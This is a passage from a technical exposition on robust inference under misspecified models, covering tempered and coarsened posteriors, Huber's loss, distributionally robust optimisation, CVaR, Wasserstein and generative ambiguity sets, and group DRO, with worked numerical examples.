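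$$\pi_\eta(\theta \mid y) \;\propto\; \pi(\theta) \prod_{i=1}^n p_\theta(y_i)^{\eta}$$

At $\eta = 1$ this is ordinary Bayesian updating, and at $\eta = 0$ the data have no effect. For values in between, $n$ observations count roughly as much as $\eta n$ observations would in the ordinary posterior. In the insect example, $\eta = 1/3$ makes the posterior variance $12/n$, which equals the sandwich value.

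The difficulty is to find the right $\eta$ without knowing how the model is wrong. Grünwald and van Ommen's method, SafeBayes, works as follows:

1. Take a list of candidate values, from 1 down to $2^{-8}$.
2. For each candidate, go through the observations in order and compute the tempered posterior from the earlier observations alone.
3. Work out the loss $-\log p_\theta(y_i)$ of every model on the next observation, and average these losses over the posterior.
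4. Add up the averages, and keep the candidate with the lowest total.

Step 3 averages the losses of individual models, whereas the usual Bayesian criterion takes the loss of the averaged prediction. The averaged prediction hides the problem, and the usual criterion tends to choose an $\eta$ close to 1. SafeBayes needed about twice as many observations to reach the same error in the wrong-model experiment as in the correct-model one, which is reasonable when half of them carry little information. It did slightly worse than ordinary Bayesian inference when the model was correct, and it requires a new posterior for each observation and candidate value of $\eta$.

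Other methods choose $\eta$ so that the intervals have their stated coverage. Onizuka derives the formula $\eta = \mathrm{tr}(J)/\mathrm{tr}(K)$, where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, by matching the posterior to the sandwich variance. In the simulations with uneven noise, this formula raised coverage to between 92% and 94%. An older matching formula gave 45% coverage with 100 observations, much worse than no correction.

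Syring and Martin's 2019 method draws many artificial data sets from the real one and searches for the $\eta$ at which 95% of the resulting intervals contain the original estimate. This is slow because each artificial data set needs its own posterior at every candidate $\eta$. When Onizuka applied the method to the publication counts of 915 biochemists, it took 1,549 seconds, while each of the formulas took less than two. It gave $\eta = 0.445$, and three formulas gave values from 0.315 to 0.456.

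*Fast Calibration of Generalized Posteriors via Dirichlet Reweighting* (Sugasawa, 2026) avoids most of the repeated work by reweighting one set of posterior samples. In a regression with 100 observations, this cut the average time from 130.7 seconds to 2.7, with coverage of 95.0% against 93.3%. The argument for the method is heuristic, with no formal guarantee of coverage. People who care more about prediction than intervals can instead choose the $\eta$ that does best on held-out data, which *Bayesian inference for the learning rate in Generalised Bayesian inference* (2025) calls straightforward.

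A single learning rate often cannot correct the posterior variance of every parameter. Suppose we estimate two means with a model that gives both measurements a variance of 1, when the true variances are 1 and 5. Onizuka's formula gives $\eta = 1/3$, so both posterior variances are $3/n$. The 95% interval then covers the first mean more than 99.9% of the time, but covers the second only 87% of the time. *Location–Scale Calibration for Generalized Posteriors* (2025) rescales the posterior samples with the full sandwich matrix, so that in large samples the intervals do not depend on $\eta$.

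Tempering also does not change which model is closest. With plenty of data, the tempered Poisson posterior still centres on a mean of 4 and predicts that 1.8% of nets will be empty.

### Conditioning on nearby data

Miller and Dunson (2015), in *Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening*, derive the learning rate from a statement about how wrong the model might be. They imagine ideal data that follow the model exactly, and treat the real observations as a slightly corrupted copy. Ordinary updating conditions on the ideal data being equal to the observations. Miller and Dunson condition on the two being close, meaning that the relative entropy between them is below some threshold. Nobody knows the right threshold, so they give it an exponential distribution with mean $1/\alpha$. The result is approximately a tempered posterior with

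$$\eta = \frac{1}{1 + n/\alpha}$$

The data then carry no more weight than $\alpha$ observations would, however many there are. Miller and Dunson's example is a test of whether the probability of an outcome is exactly one half. If corruption could plausibly shift the observed frequency by about 0.02, their rule gives $\alpha = 1/(2 \times 0.02^2) = 1250$.

Suppose the true chance is one half, but recording errors raise the frequency to 0.51 in 100,000 trials. If one half and a uniform spread of alternatives are equally probable beforehand, the ordinary posterior gives one half a probability of about one in two million. The coarsened posterior treats the data as if they came from about 1,235 trials and gives one half a probability of 96%. If the frequency is instead 0.56, well outside the tolerance, that probability falls to 0.4%.

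The drawback is that the posterior never narrows to a point, even with unlimited data. If the real corruption is smaller than the tolerance, we discard usable information. We have to set the tolerance from knowledge of the subject, but it is easier for a scientist to discuss than a learning rate.

### Replacing the likelihood with a loss

We can also drop the likelihood and update directly on whatever loss matters for the task:

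$$\pi_\ell(\theta \mid y) \;\propto\; \pi(\theta)\, \exp\Big(-\eta \sum_{i=1}^n \ell(\theta, y_i)\Big)$$

Jewson explains that the ordinary posterior is the distribution $q$ over $\theta$ that minimises the expected value of $-\log p_\theta(y)$ plus the relative entropy $R(q\|\pi)$ from the prior. This criterion still makes sense when every model is wrong, and when we replace $-\log p$ with another loss. With the 0-or-1 loss, for example, the posterior in the two-classifier problem moves to B, which makes fewer mistakes.

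Replacing $-\log p$ with another loss leaves the scale of the loss undetermined. Probabilities must add up to 1, which fixes the scale of $-\log p$, but multiplying any other loss by ten makes the posterior much narrower without changing which $\theta$ is best. *When Is Generalized Bayes Bayesian?* (2026) therefore treats the learning rate $\eta$ as a part of the user's preferences that the user has to calibrate. *Calibration-Free Robust Bayesian Inference for Discrete Unnormalized Models* (2026) reports tests of one loss-based posterior with learning rates from a quarter to four times the calibrated value. Lower rates made the intervals too wide, and higher ones made them miss the truth far too often. For discrete unnormalized models, the paper proposes an alternative with no learning rate.

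If the original model was correct after all, other losses usually give less precise estimates than the likelihood.

### Contaminated data

Sometimes the model is right for most of the data, and the rest could be anything. The statistician Peter Huber described this situation in 1964 as a mixture:

$$g = (1-\varepsilon)\,p_\theta + \varepsilon\, Q$$

A fraction $\varepsilon$ of the data comes from an arbitrary distribution $Q$, which might represent broken sensors or typing errors. The aim is now to recover the $\theta$ of the good data, which may be far from the $\theta$ that most closely fits the whole mixture.

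Suppose 95% of the data come from a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the other 5% are all equal to 100. The overall mean is $0.05 \times 100 = 5$ and the standard deviation is about 21.8. These are also the parameters of the closest normal distribution, which describes neither group. The median $m$ has half of the data below it, so

$$0.95\,\Phi(m) = 0.5, \qquad m \approx 0.07$$

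where $\Phi(m)$ is the probability that a standard normal value is below $m$. If someone changes the bad values to a million, the mean rises to 50,000 and the median stays where it is. The median does not remove the error completely, and more data will not shrink the remaining 0.07. As the bad share approaches one half, the possible error becomes unlimited.

With clean normal data, the variance of the median is about 57% higher than that of the mean. Huber's loss is a compromise between the two. For a residual $u$, the gap between an observation and its prediction, it is

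$$\rho_c(u) = \begin{cases} \tfrac12 u^2 & |u| \le c \\ c|u| - \tfrac12 c^2 & |u| > c \end{cases}$$

Small residuals count as they do for the mean, but no point's pull on the estimate can exceed $c$. With the common setting $c = 1.345$, the estimate in the example is about 0.09, and precision on clean data falls by only about 5%. A lower $c$ gives more protection but reduces precision further. In regression, Huber's loss limits the influence of extreme outcomes but not of extreme inputs, so one point with an extreme input can still tilt the fitted line.

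Tempering does not help here, because the posterior still centres near 5 if the prior is weak. Bayesians have traditionally used models with heavier tails, such as Student's t distribution, although Jewson cites cases in which even its tails were too light for outliers to be ignored. Another approach is to change the measure of closeness. The *total variation distance* between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. Moving 5% of the data changes it by at most 0.05, whether the points move to 100 or to a million. *Robustifying likelihoods by optimistically re-weighting data* (2023) shows that using this distance instead of relative entropy in Miller and Dunson's approach leads, in large samples, to a method that reweights individual observations, giving less weight to those the model cannot account for.

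All of these methods assume that outliers are unwanted. Jewson notes that outliers may just as well come from something missing in the model. If the values in the example are insurance claims and the 100s are real floods, then 5 is the correct average cost, and an insurer who set premiums by the median would collect too little to cover its claims.

### Sets of probabilities

An analyst can keep a set of distributions instead of one and report the range of answers they give. A Bayesian network breaks a joint distribution into a table of probabilities for each variable given its direct causes or other parents. A *credal network* represents a set of distributions by replacing the single numbers in these tables with sets, often intervals.

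Suppose a car with a clear tail pipe has a probability between 0.97 and 0.99 of starting, a car with a blocked pipe never starts, and the probability of a blockage is between 0.001 and 0.05. The probability of starting then lies between $0.95 \times 0.97 \approx 0.92$ and $0.999 \times 0.99 \approx 0.99$. In larger networks the ranges can become too wide to be useful, and exact calculation is harder than in an ordinary Bayesian network. The intervals can also be wrong. On the prankster's street, for example, the car starts only 49% of the time.

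### Choosing a model known to be too simple

Designers sometimes choose a misspecified model deliberately, partly because simple models are easier to interpret. Miller and Dunson fitted mixtures of normal distributions to data from two groups with slightly skewed distributions. As the sample grew, the ordinary posterior added more and more components to reproduce the exact shapes, which obscured the two groups, whereas the coarsened posterior kept two components.

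A simple model also needs less data. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (Gazi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reviews systems that interact with people and learn from the results of their own actions, such as HeartSteps, a health app that learns when to suggest a walk. Such an app gets few chances to learn about each user, and people who receive too many unhelpful messages may delete it. With so little data, a richer model would make the early decisions erratic, so designers often use a model of users' responses that they know is too simple.

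An app might have to estimate the effect of a suggestion in each of ten situations from 40 noisy measurements, four per situation. The noise has standard deviation 1, and the true effects vary around their average with standard deviation 0.2. Ten separate estimates have an expected squared error of $1/4 = 0.25$ each. A single estimate for all ten situations wrongly assumes that the effects are equal, but its expected squared error is only $1/40 + 0.2^2 = 0.065$. The separate estimates become more accurate only with more than 225 measurements in total.

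When a system's choices determine what data it collects next, a wrong model does more than bias the estimates. Gazi and colleagues describe a result by Guo and Xu about LinUCB, a standard algorithm that assumes a linear relation between circumstances and reward. When the true relation is not linear, the algorithm's choices may never stabilise, and repeated runs in the same environment can produce different behaviour. Researchers who later analyse the data with ordinary regression may then get results that do not replicate.

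Pooling data from many users can cause similar trouble. If the model is wrong and the rule switches abruptly between actions, one user's treatment may remain unpredictable however many other users join. Gazi and colleagues report that, under some further conditions, rules whose action probabilities change smoothly with the estimates allow valid statistical analysis. The estimates are still less precise than they would be if the users' data were independent.

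## Training against a worst case within set limits

A designer who cannot find the right model can still list the ways in which the current one may be wrong, and choose the decision that does best in the worst of those cases. *Robust optimisation* does this for uncertain numbers such as prices or fuel consumption. If $x$ is the decision, $z$ stands for the uncertain numbers and $Z$ is the set of values they might take, the problem is

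$$\min_{x}\; \max_{z \in Z}\; \ell(x, z)$$

Soyster proposed this approach in 1973, according to the survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024). The inner maximum describes an imaginary adversary who sees the decision and then picks the values that make it perform worst.

### An adversary with a budget

Dietterich notes that the best solution to a planning problem often lies on the boundary of the constraints, where the model is most likely to be wrong. A delivery route that uses the last litre of fuel fails if consumption is slightly higher than expected. An adversary that controls every parameter exposes such weaknesses, but it can also make the worst case so bad that any solution protecting against it is very poor.

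Suppose a plan depends on ten coefficients. Each may be off by 1, and each error in the harmful direction adds 1 to the loss, so the worst-case loss is 10. If a second plan always has a loss of 6, robust optimisation selects the second plan. But if the ten errors are independent and equally likely to help or harm, the chance that all ten do harm is only about 1 in 1,000.

The remedy is to limit the adversary's total interference. If $\delta_i$ is the change to coefficient $i$, the adversary must respect a budget $B$:

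$$\sum_i |\delta_i| \le B$$

With $B = 3$, the plan's worst-case loss is 3, less than the certain loss of 6. The budget $B$ is a judgement about how errors combine, and it can be too small. In the example with independent errors, harmful and helpful errors partly cancel, but the net loss still exceeds 3 about 17% of the time and 6 about 1% of the time. Dietterich suggests solving the problem for several values of $B$ to see how much each level of protection reduces performance. For linear problems with linear limits on the errors, this takes little computation because the protected problem is still a linear program.

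### Regularisation as a budget

The penalties on complicated models used to reduce overfitting can amount to a budget of this kind. The clearest case is the linear support vector machine (SVM), a classifier for two classes labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$. For an input $x$, it predicts the sign of $w \cdot x + b$, where $w$ is a list of weights and $b$ is a constant. Its *hinge loss*, $\max\{1 - y(w\cdot x + b),\, 0\}$, is zero for points far enough onto the correct side of the boundary, and increases linearly as points move from there toward the wrong side.

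Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, let an adversary shift each training input $x_i$ by some $\delta_i$. They proved that the two problems below have the same solutions:

$$\min_{w,b}\; \max_{\sum_i \|\delta_i\|^* \le c}\; \sum_{i} \max\{1 - y_i(w\cdot (x_i - \delta_i) + b),\, 0\}$$

$$\min_{w,b}\; c\,\|w\| + \sum_{i} \max\{1 - y_i(w\cdot x_i + b),\, 0\}$$

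The equivalence has exact conditions:

- No linear classifier separates the two classes in the training data without error.
- The hinge losses are summed. If we average them over $N$ points, the penalty becomes $c/N$ times the norm.
- The budget $c$ limits the total of all the shifts, and the labels stay as they are.
- The penalty is the norm of $w$ itself and not its square, and $b$ carries no penalty.
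- The size of a shift is its *dual norm* $\|\delta\|^*$, the largest value of $\delta \cdot v$ over all $v$ with $\|v\| \le 1$. Ordinary Euclidean length is its own dual. If the penalty is the sum of the absolute weights, the size of a shift is its largest change in any one feature.

The proof uses the slope of the hinge loss. A shift of size $s$ raises one point's loss by at most $s\|w\|$, so a total budget of $c$ adds at most $c\|w\|$. The adversary reaches this maximum by using the whole budget on one misclassified point. For example, with a single feature, $w = 2$ and $b = 0$, a point at $x = -0.5$ with label $+1$ has a loss of 2. Moving it to $-0.8$ raises the loss to 2.6, an increase of $0.3 \times 2$. Moving a correctly classified point from $1$ to $0.7$ would leave its loss at zero. If the data were separable, a small budget might therefore not raise the loss at all, and the penalty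 would overstate the worst case.

Standard SVMs penalise the squared norm. Xu and colleagues point out that the squared and unsquared penalties give the same classifiers once we adjust the coefficient, but then the coefficient is no longer the budget. If the penalty is $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2$ and training produces weights $\hat w$, matching the gradients of the two penalties at $\hat w$ gives a budget of $\lambda\|\hat w\|$. Dietterich calls the coefficient itself the budget in his address, but this is true only for the unsquared norm.

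Earlier robust classifiers let every point shift by up to $c$ at the same time. With 1,000 training points, the total shift could reach $1{,}000c$, and the penalty could be a thousand times larger. Xu and colleagues think this is why ordinary regularised SVMs often beat those classifiers when the disturbance is just noise. They also propose setting $c$ from what is known about the noise, for instance by simulating the total shift and choosing a value it exceeds only 5% of the time.

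Xu and colleagues extended the result to kernel SVMs, which transform the inputs before drawing a straight boundary. For these SVMs, the budget limits shifts of the transformed data. They argued that protection against these shifts carries over to the original inputs, but Forghani and Sadoghi (2013) offered a counterexample in *Comment on "Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines"*. The linear result does not depend on this claim.

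### From uncertain numbers to uncertain distributions

Robust optimisation treats every value in $Z$ alike, however improbable it is. *Distributionally robust optimisation* (DRO) keeps the probabilities but makes them uncertain. For a model $h$ and an ambiguity set $\mathcal{U}$ of distributions, it solves

$$\min_{h}\; \max_{Q \in \mathcal{U}}\; \mathbb{E}_{Q}[L(h(x), y)]$$

Kuhn and colleagues trace the approach to a 1958 study by Herbert Scarf of how much stock a seller should order when only the mean and variance of demand are known. Very different distributions can share a mean and variance. A standard normal variable has mean 0 and variance 1, but so does one that equals 0 in 99% of cases and otherwise is 10 or −10 with equal probability. When data are plentiful, researchers therefore usually use the set of all distributions within some radius of the training data. The measure of distance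 then determines what the adversary can do.

### Reweighting the observed cases

A *φ-divergence* compares two distributions through the ratio of their probabilities:

$$D_\phi(Q\|P) = \mathbb{E}_P\!\left[\phi\!\left(\frac{q}{p}\right)\right]$$

Here $\phi$ is a convex function with $\phi(1) = 0$. Choosing $\phi(t) = t\ln t$ gives relative entropy, and $\phi(t) = (t-1)^2$ gives the χ²-divergence. If $P$ gives each of $N$ training examples probability $1/N$, the adversary can only multiply these probabilities by weights $r_i \ge 0$ that average 1. The worst-case loss is

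$$\max_{r}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N r_i L_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \frac1N \sum_{i=1}^N \phi(r_i) \le \rho$$

Ten equally likely losses, 1 to 10, have mean 5.5 and standard deviation 2.87. For the χ²-divergence and a small radius $\rho$, the worst-case mean loss is the original mean plus $\sqrt{\rho}$ times the standard deviation, or 6.41 when $\rho = 0.1$. The adversary raises the probability of the largest loss from 10% to about 15% and cuts that of the smallest to about 5%. The same radius in relative entropy gives 6.77, so a radius is hard to interpret unless its divergence is specified.

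Searching over all the weights is unnecessary because the problem has a *dual*, an equivalent minimisation over two numbers:

$$\max_{D_\phi(Q\|P) \le \rho} \mathbb{E}_Q[L] \;=\; \min_{\lambda > 0,\; \mu}\; \Big\{\lambda\rho + \mu + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_P\big[\phi^*\big(\tfrac{L-\mu}{\lambda}\big)\big]\Big\}$$

where $\phi^*(s)$ is the largest value of $st - \phi(t)$ over $t \ge 0$. We can read $\lambda$ as the price that the adversary pays per unit of divergence. For relative entropy, one number is enough:

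$$\min_{\lambda > 0}\; \big\{\lambda\rho + \lambda \ln \mathbb{E}_P[e^{L/\lambda}]\big\}$$

The logarithm is the same as in the decision rule for misspecified models, but with losses in place of utilities. Here the radius determines $\lambda$, which the decision maker chose in that rule.

### Conditional value at risk

*Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) is the average outcome over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of cases. For the losses 1 to 10 and $\alpha = 0.2$, it is the average of 9 and 10, or 9.5. Investors use it when a good average would not make up for ruin. Dietterich gives the example of managing an endangered species, where the expected result may look good even though the species dies out a quarter of the time.

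CVaR looks like a statement about attitudes to risk, but it equals a worst case over distributions:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(L) = \max_{r}\; \mathbb{E}_P[rL] \quad \text{subject to} \quad 0 \le r \le \frac1\alpha, \quad \mathbb{E}_P[r] = 1$$

An adversary who may multiply any probability by at most $1/\alpha$ does best by applying the full multiplier to the largest losses. The worst fraction $\alpha$ of cases then has total probability $\alpha \times 1/\alpha = 1$ and the other cases have probability zero, so the expected loss is the average over that fraction. In the example, the multiplier is 5, so the probabilities of the losses 9 and 10 each rise from 0.1 to 0.5, and the expected loss is 9.5. The set of distributions the adversary can choose from is a φ-divergence set in which $\phi$ is zero up to $1/\alpha$ and infinite beyond.

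To minimise CVaR in training, it helps to avoid sorting the losses. For any number $t$ and any permitted weights,

$$\mathbb{E}_P[rL] = t + \mathbb{E}_P[r(L-t)] \;\le\; t + \frac1\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_P[\max\{L-t,\,0\}]$$

The two sides are equal when $t$ is the threshold at which the worst fraction begins and the adversary uses the best weights. This gives the dual

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(L) = \min_{t}\; \Big\{t + \frac1\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_P[\max\{L-t,\,0\}]\Big\}$$

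At $t = 8$ the example gives $8 + 5 \times (0.1 + 0.2) = 9.5$, and at $t = 7$ it gives 10. A training program can adjust $t$ together with the model's weights.

Other risk measures share this link with CVaR. Kuhn and colleagues cite a theorem from mathematical finance showing that, under a mild technical condition, every *coherent* risk measure is a worst-case expectation over some set of distributions. Coherent measures satisfy a few axioms, including that pooling two risks never increases their total. Dietterich points to a related theorem for plans that unfold over many steps, and concludes that acting conservatively gives robustness to model errors.

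### Moving the cases

An adversary who only reweights examples cannot produce a new one, since any outcome with probability zero stays at zero. The *Wasserstein distance* removes this restriction by measuring how far one would have to move probability to turn one distribution into another:

$$W_p(Q, P) = \Big(\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\|z - \tilde z\|^p\big]\Big)^{1/p}$$

The minimum is over all plans $\pi$ for pairing the cases $z$ of $P$ with the cases $\tilde z$ of $Q$. If a tenth of the cases move by 3 and the rest don't move, $W_1$ is at most 0.3.

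Birrell and Shen (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees for Distributionally Robust Optimization with Optimal Transport and OT-Regularized Divergences*, work from the dual form. When $c(z,\tilde z)$ is the cost of moving a case from $z$ to $\tilde z$ and $r$ limits the average cost, it is

$$\max_{Q}\, \mathbb{E}_Q[L] = \min_{\lambda \ge 0}\; \Big\{\lambda r + \mathbb{E}_P\Big[\max_{\tilde z}\,\{L(\tilde z) - \lambda\, c(z, \tilde z)\}\Big]\Big\}$$

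For each training case, the inner maximization searches for a nearby case with a much higher loss, subject to a penalty of $\lambda$ per unit of movement. In a linear SVM, for example, suppose movement is measured by the dual norm of the shift in the inputs and labels cannot change. If $\lambda$ is below $\|w\|$, the hinge loss eventually grows faster than the penalty, so the inner maximum is infinite. If $\lambda$ is at least $\|w\|$, no shift raises the loss by more than the penalty. The minimum over $\lambda$ is therefore at $\lambda = \|w\|$, and the worst-case loss is the average hinge loss plus $r\|w\|$.

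This is the SVM penalty again, but it now holds for separable data too, because the adversary may split a case and move a tiny share of its probability very far away. The adversary of Xu and colleagues had to shift whole points. The argument assumes that inputs can take any value. If they are pixel intensities between 0 and 1, the penalty is only an upper bound.

With neural networks, the inner maximum is hard to find. *Adversarial training* approximates it by altering each training input, within a small radius, in the direction that raises the loss most. Birrell and Shen also analyse sets that let the adversary reweight the examples and then move them, so that training concentrates on the hardest altered examples.

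### Choosing the size and shape of the set

People choose a radius for two different purposes. If the aim is to guard against sampling error, the radius should shrink towards zero as data accumulate, and DRO turns into ordinary training. The radius has to stay fixed when it guards against a real difference between training and use, because more training data don't reduce that difference.

For a fixed radius, Birrell and Shen bound the gap between the lowest worst-case loss computed from $n$ examples and the one that unlimited data would give. If losses lie between 0 and $\beta$, the probability that the gap exceeds $2D_n + \varepsilon$ in a given direction is at most

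$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{2 n\varepsilon^2}{\beta^2}\right)$$

where $D_n$ measures how rich the model class is and, under suitable assumptions, shrinks as $n$ grows. With losses between 0 and 1, 1,000 examples and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, this is about 0.7%. The bound assumes that the training examples are independent draws from $P$, and it says nothing about whether the deployment distribution lies within the radius.

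Knowledge of what is wrong with the data is a better guide. Şen, Selvi and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Data Fusion in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, match the set to the flaw:

| Flaw in the data | Ambiguity set | Radius |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement noise of limited size | $\infty$-Wasserstein, in which no case moves further than the radius | Largest possible noise |
| Outliers | Total variation | Share of outliers |
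| Samples from a shifted population | 2-Wasserstein | Size of the shift |

Using the last row requires an estimate of the shift, which usually requires some data from where the model will be used or from earlier shifts.

### Caution and bad data

A large ambiguity set can produce a model that performs poorly under typical conditions because it was trained to guard against distributions that never occur. A designer with several sources of evidence can reduce this problem by building a set around each source and protecting only against distributions that lie in all of them. For example, a small hospital might build one set around its own few records and another around the records of a large medical centre whose patients are somewhat different.

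The calculation takes a lot of computing power. For Wasserstein sets, exact methods must consider every combination of one case from each source, which is a million combinations for three sources of 100 cases. Şen and colleagues developed an approximation whose computation grows only in proportion to the total number of cases. When they used it to train a classifier from noisy averages and histograms, the classifier fell short of the best achievable result by roughly half as much as one trained on any single set.

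Reweighting also magnifies the effect of bad data. If the loss of 10 in the earlier example comes from a mislabelled photograph, CVaR with $\alpha = 0.2$ gives it half of the total weight. The median and Huber's loss instead limit the influence of extreme points. Kuhn and colleagues note that many estimators from robust statistics result from optimising for the *best* distribution in an ambiguity set instead of the worst. A designer who expects both recording errors and a real shift must therefore use something other than these formulas to decide which large losses are genuine.

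### When reweighting returns the ordinary classifier

Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, found a more basic problem with φ-divergence sets in classification. With the 0-or-1 loss, every mistake costs the same, so the adversary can do no better than move weight from right answers to wrong ones. How much damage this does depends only on the error rate $e$. For the CVaR set, the worst-case error rate is

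$$\min\{e/\alpha,\; 1\}$$

With $\alpha = 0.2$, an ordinary error rate of 5% becomes a worst-case rate of 25%, and 10% becomes 50%. The classifier with the lowest ordinary error rate also has the lowest worst-case rate, as long as the worst-case rate stays below 100%. Hu and colleagues proved this for φ-divergence sets in general.

In practice, classifiers train on a smoother loss, such as the logistic loss, whose worst case depends on more than the error rate. But Hu and colleagues showed that, with unlimited data and a model class that contains every function, DRO still has a solution that makes the same predictions as the best ordinary classifier. For binary classifiers with limited data and models, they showed that a solution of DRO is also a solution, or at least a stationary point, of ordinary training with a steeper loss, which reacts more strongly to outliers.

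Their experiments with linear classifiers fit this account. With relative entropy and a radius of 0.5, φ-divergence DRO had a higher ordinary error rate than ERM on all eight data sets. On a collection of satellite images, the rate was 25.2% with ERM and 30.8% with DRO. Since worst-case error rises with ordinary error, DRO also had a higher worst-case error, which it was meant to reduce.

Hu and colleagues' remedy is to sort the examples into groups and let the adversary change only the proportions of the groups, an idea close to group DRO. Suppose classifier A misclassifies 2% of cases from a common class and 40% from a rare one, while B misclassifies 8% and 12%. With nine common cases to each rare one, A has the lower error rate, 5.8% against 8.4%. If the proportions are reversed, A's error rate is 36.2% and B's is 11.6%. A still does better against an adversary who can reweight single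 cases, but B can do better against one who must reweight whole classes.

When the groups were the classes, this method lowered the worst-case error on seven of the eight data sets and left it practically unchanged on the satellite images. On a data set of printed letters, the worst-case error fell from 36.6% to 22.5%, while the ordinary error rose from 14.3% to 19.3%. The person who defines the groups has to judge whether their proportions are likely enough to change to justify that increase.

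The finding does not apply to Wasserstein sets or to regression, where the training loss is usually also the loss that matters. It also fails when mistakes carry different losses. A classifier with a loss of 10 in 1% of cases has a lower average loss than one with a loss of 1 in 15% of cases (0.10 against 0.15), but a higher CVaR at $\alpha = 0.01$ (10 against 1).

### Shifts outside the set

The chosen radius doesn't protect against a shift that is too large for the set or of a kind the set leaves out. The car on the prankster's street failed to start 2.1% of the time in the training data and 51% of the time afterwards. An adversary who may multiply probabilities by up to 5 can raise the failure rate only to 10.5%. Covering the prankster would take a multiplier of about 24, or $\alpha \approx 0.04$, and nobody would choose that without some reason to expect trouble.

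A Wasserstein set that forbids label changes excludes this shift at any radius, because the fuel and battery readings stay the same and only the outcomes change. The designer can allow label changes by assigning them a finite distance, but must then decide how large a change in the fuel reading counts the same as one changed outcome. Neither kind of adversary can give the insect classifier a leaf correctly labelled "not an insect", because that label is not among the 54 possible answers.

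### Ambiguity sets from generative models

In 2025 and 2026, researchers tried to let the adversary generate new but realistic cases. Wen and Yang (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Diffusion Ambiguity Modeling*, argue that φ-divergence sets contain too few distributions because they cannot add new cases, and that Wasserstein sets are hard to handle with neural networks. They say the usual approximations admit unrealistic data and produce overcautious models.

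Their adversary controls a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise from training examples and can then turn pure noise into new ones. If $\theta$ stands for the network's weights and $P_\theta$ for the distribution of its output, the problem is

$$\min_{h}\; \max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{P_\theta}[L(h(x), y)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad J(\theta) \le \varepsilon$$

where $J(\theta)$ is the network's error in removing noise from the real training data. The adversary may distort the generator, but only while it can still reproduce those data reasonably well.

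This works because a low $J$ limits the relative entropy $R(P\|P_\theta)$, the reverse of the usual $R(P_\theta\|P)$. Suppose the reference probabilities are $(0.9, 0.1, 0)$ and the adversary moves 5% of the probability to the third outcome, giving $(0.855, 0.095, 0.05)$. The usual relative entropy is infinite, but the reversed one is $\ln(1/0.95) \approx 0.05$, so even a small limit allows the change. However, the reversed one depends only on the probabilities of the known cases, not on which new cases receive the rest, so any realism in the new cases has to come from the generator.

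Training alternates between the two players:

1. Starting from a generator fitted to the real data, adjust $\theta$ to raise the model's loss minus a penalty $\mu J(\theta)$.
2. Increase $\mu$ if $J(\theta)$ is above $\varepsilon$, decrease it otherwise, and repeat.
3. Generate a data set from the resulting worst-case generator.
4. Update the model $h$ on these data and return to the first step.

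This provably approaches a stationary point, where small changes to $h$ no longer help, but it may not find the best model.

In *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Generative Ambiguity Modeling*, Wen and Yang (2026) extended the method to other generators, called it GAS-DRO, and compared it with more competitors. They trained models on Californian data from 2023 and 2024 to forecast emissions from electricity one step ahead, then tested them on 14 data sets from other years or from Texas, Queensland and the United Kingdom. The figures are mean squared errors.

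| Method | Ambiguity set | Average | Worst data set |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAS-DRO | Generators with limited $J$ | 0.0163 | 0.0509 |
| DRAGEN | Wasserstein, on a generator's internal codes | 0.0230 | 0.0681 |
| P-DRO | Relative entropy, with a generative adversary | 0.0259 | 0.0820 |
| Extra data from a diffusion model | None | 0.0271 | 0.0834 |
| KL-DRO | Relative entropy | 0.0288 | 0.0831 |
| W-DRO | Wasserstein | 0.0342 | 0.0879 |
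| Ordinary training | None | 0.0450 | 0.0946 |

GAS-DRO had the lowest error on all 14 data sets and cut the average error by 64% compared with ordinary training. Part of the gain probably comes from the generated data alone, since adding such data without an adversary gave a lower average error than the two classical forms of DRO. The 2025 paper reports the same averages for its diffusion method, so the two papers are not independent evidence. All these forecasts also come from a single training region.

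How much a shift raises the error depends on its direction as well as its size, so measuring the distance between data sets may not be a reliable way to choose a radius. According to the 2025 paper, every method did better on smaller shifts, but its full results don't support this. Queensland's data for 2021 were the furthest from the training data, at a Wasserstein distance of 0.31, and GAS-DRO's error there was 0.0186. For 2023 the distance was only 0.20, but the error was 0.0509, the highest of all. Ordinary training also did worse on the 2023 data than on the 2021 data.

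*Decision-focused learning* trains a forecaster on the quality of the decisions its forecasts lead to instead of on forecast accuracy, and *3D-Learning* (2026) applies diffusion-based sets to it. In every such use, training protects only against distributions that the generator can produce. Wen and Yang show that if the generator can come no closer than a Wasserstein distance $\Gamma$ to some possible test distribution, the adversary may underestimate the worst-case loss by an additional $L_x\Gamma$, where $L_x$ is the fastest rate at which the loss can change with the input. Knowing $\Gamma$ would require knowing which test distributions are possible. A generator fitted only to photographs of the 54 insect groups may produce insects in unfamiliar poses, but there is little reason to expect it to produce a leaf.

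## Protecting groups in the data, and results on natural shifts

*Group DRO* lets the adversary change only the proportions of groups that the designer has named, as Hu and colleagues did with classes. If $L_g(h)$ is the expected loss of model $h$ in group $g$, and $q_g$ is the weight the adversary gives that group, the problem is

$$\min_{h}\; \max_{q}\; \sum_{g=1}^{m} q_g\, L_g(h) \quad \text{subject to} \quad q_g \ge 0, \quad \sum_{g=1}^m q_g = 1$$

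The sum is linear in the weights, so the adversary maximises it by putting all the weight on the group with the highest loss. Group DRO therefore minimises the highest group loss. The designer has to know the group of every training example, but the trained model makes predictions without this information.

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, found that training can become unstable if the algorithm switches to the worst group at every step. Their algorithm moves the weights gradually:

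1. Draw an example from one of the groups and compute its loss $\ell$.
2. Multiply that group's weight by $e^{\eta_q \ell}$, where $\eta_q$ is a step size, and rescale all the weights to add up to 1.
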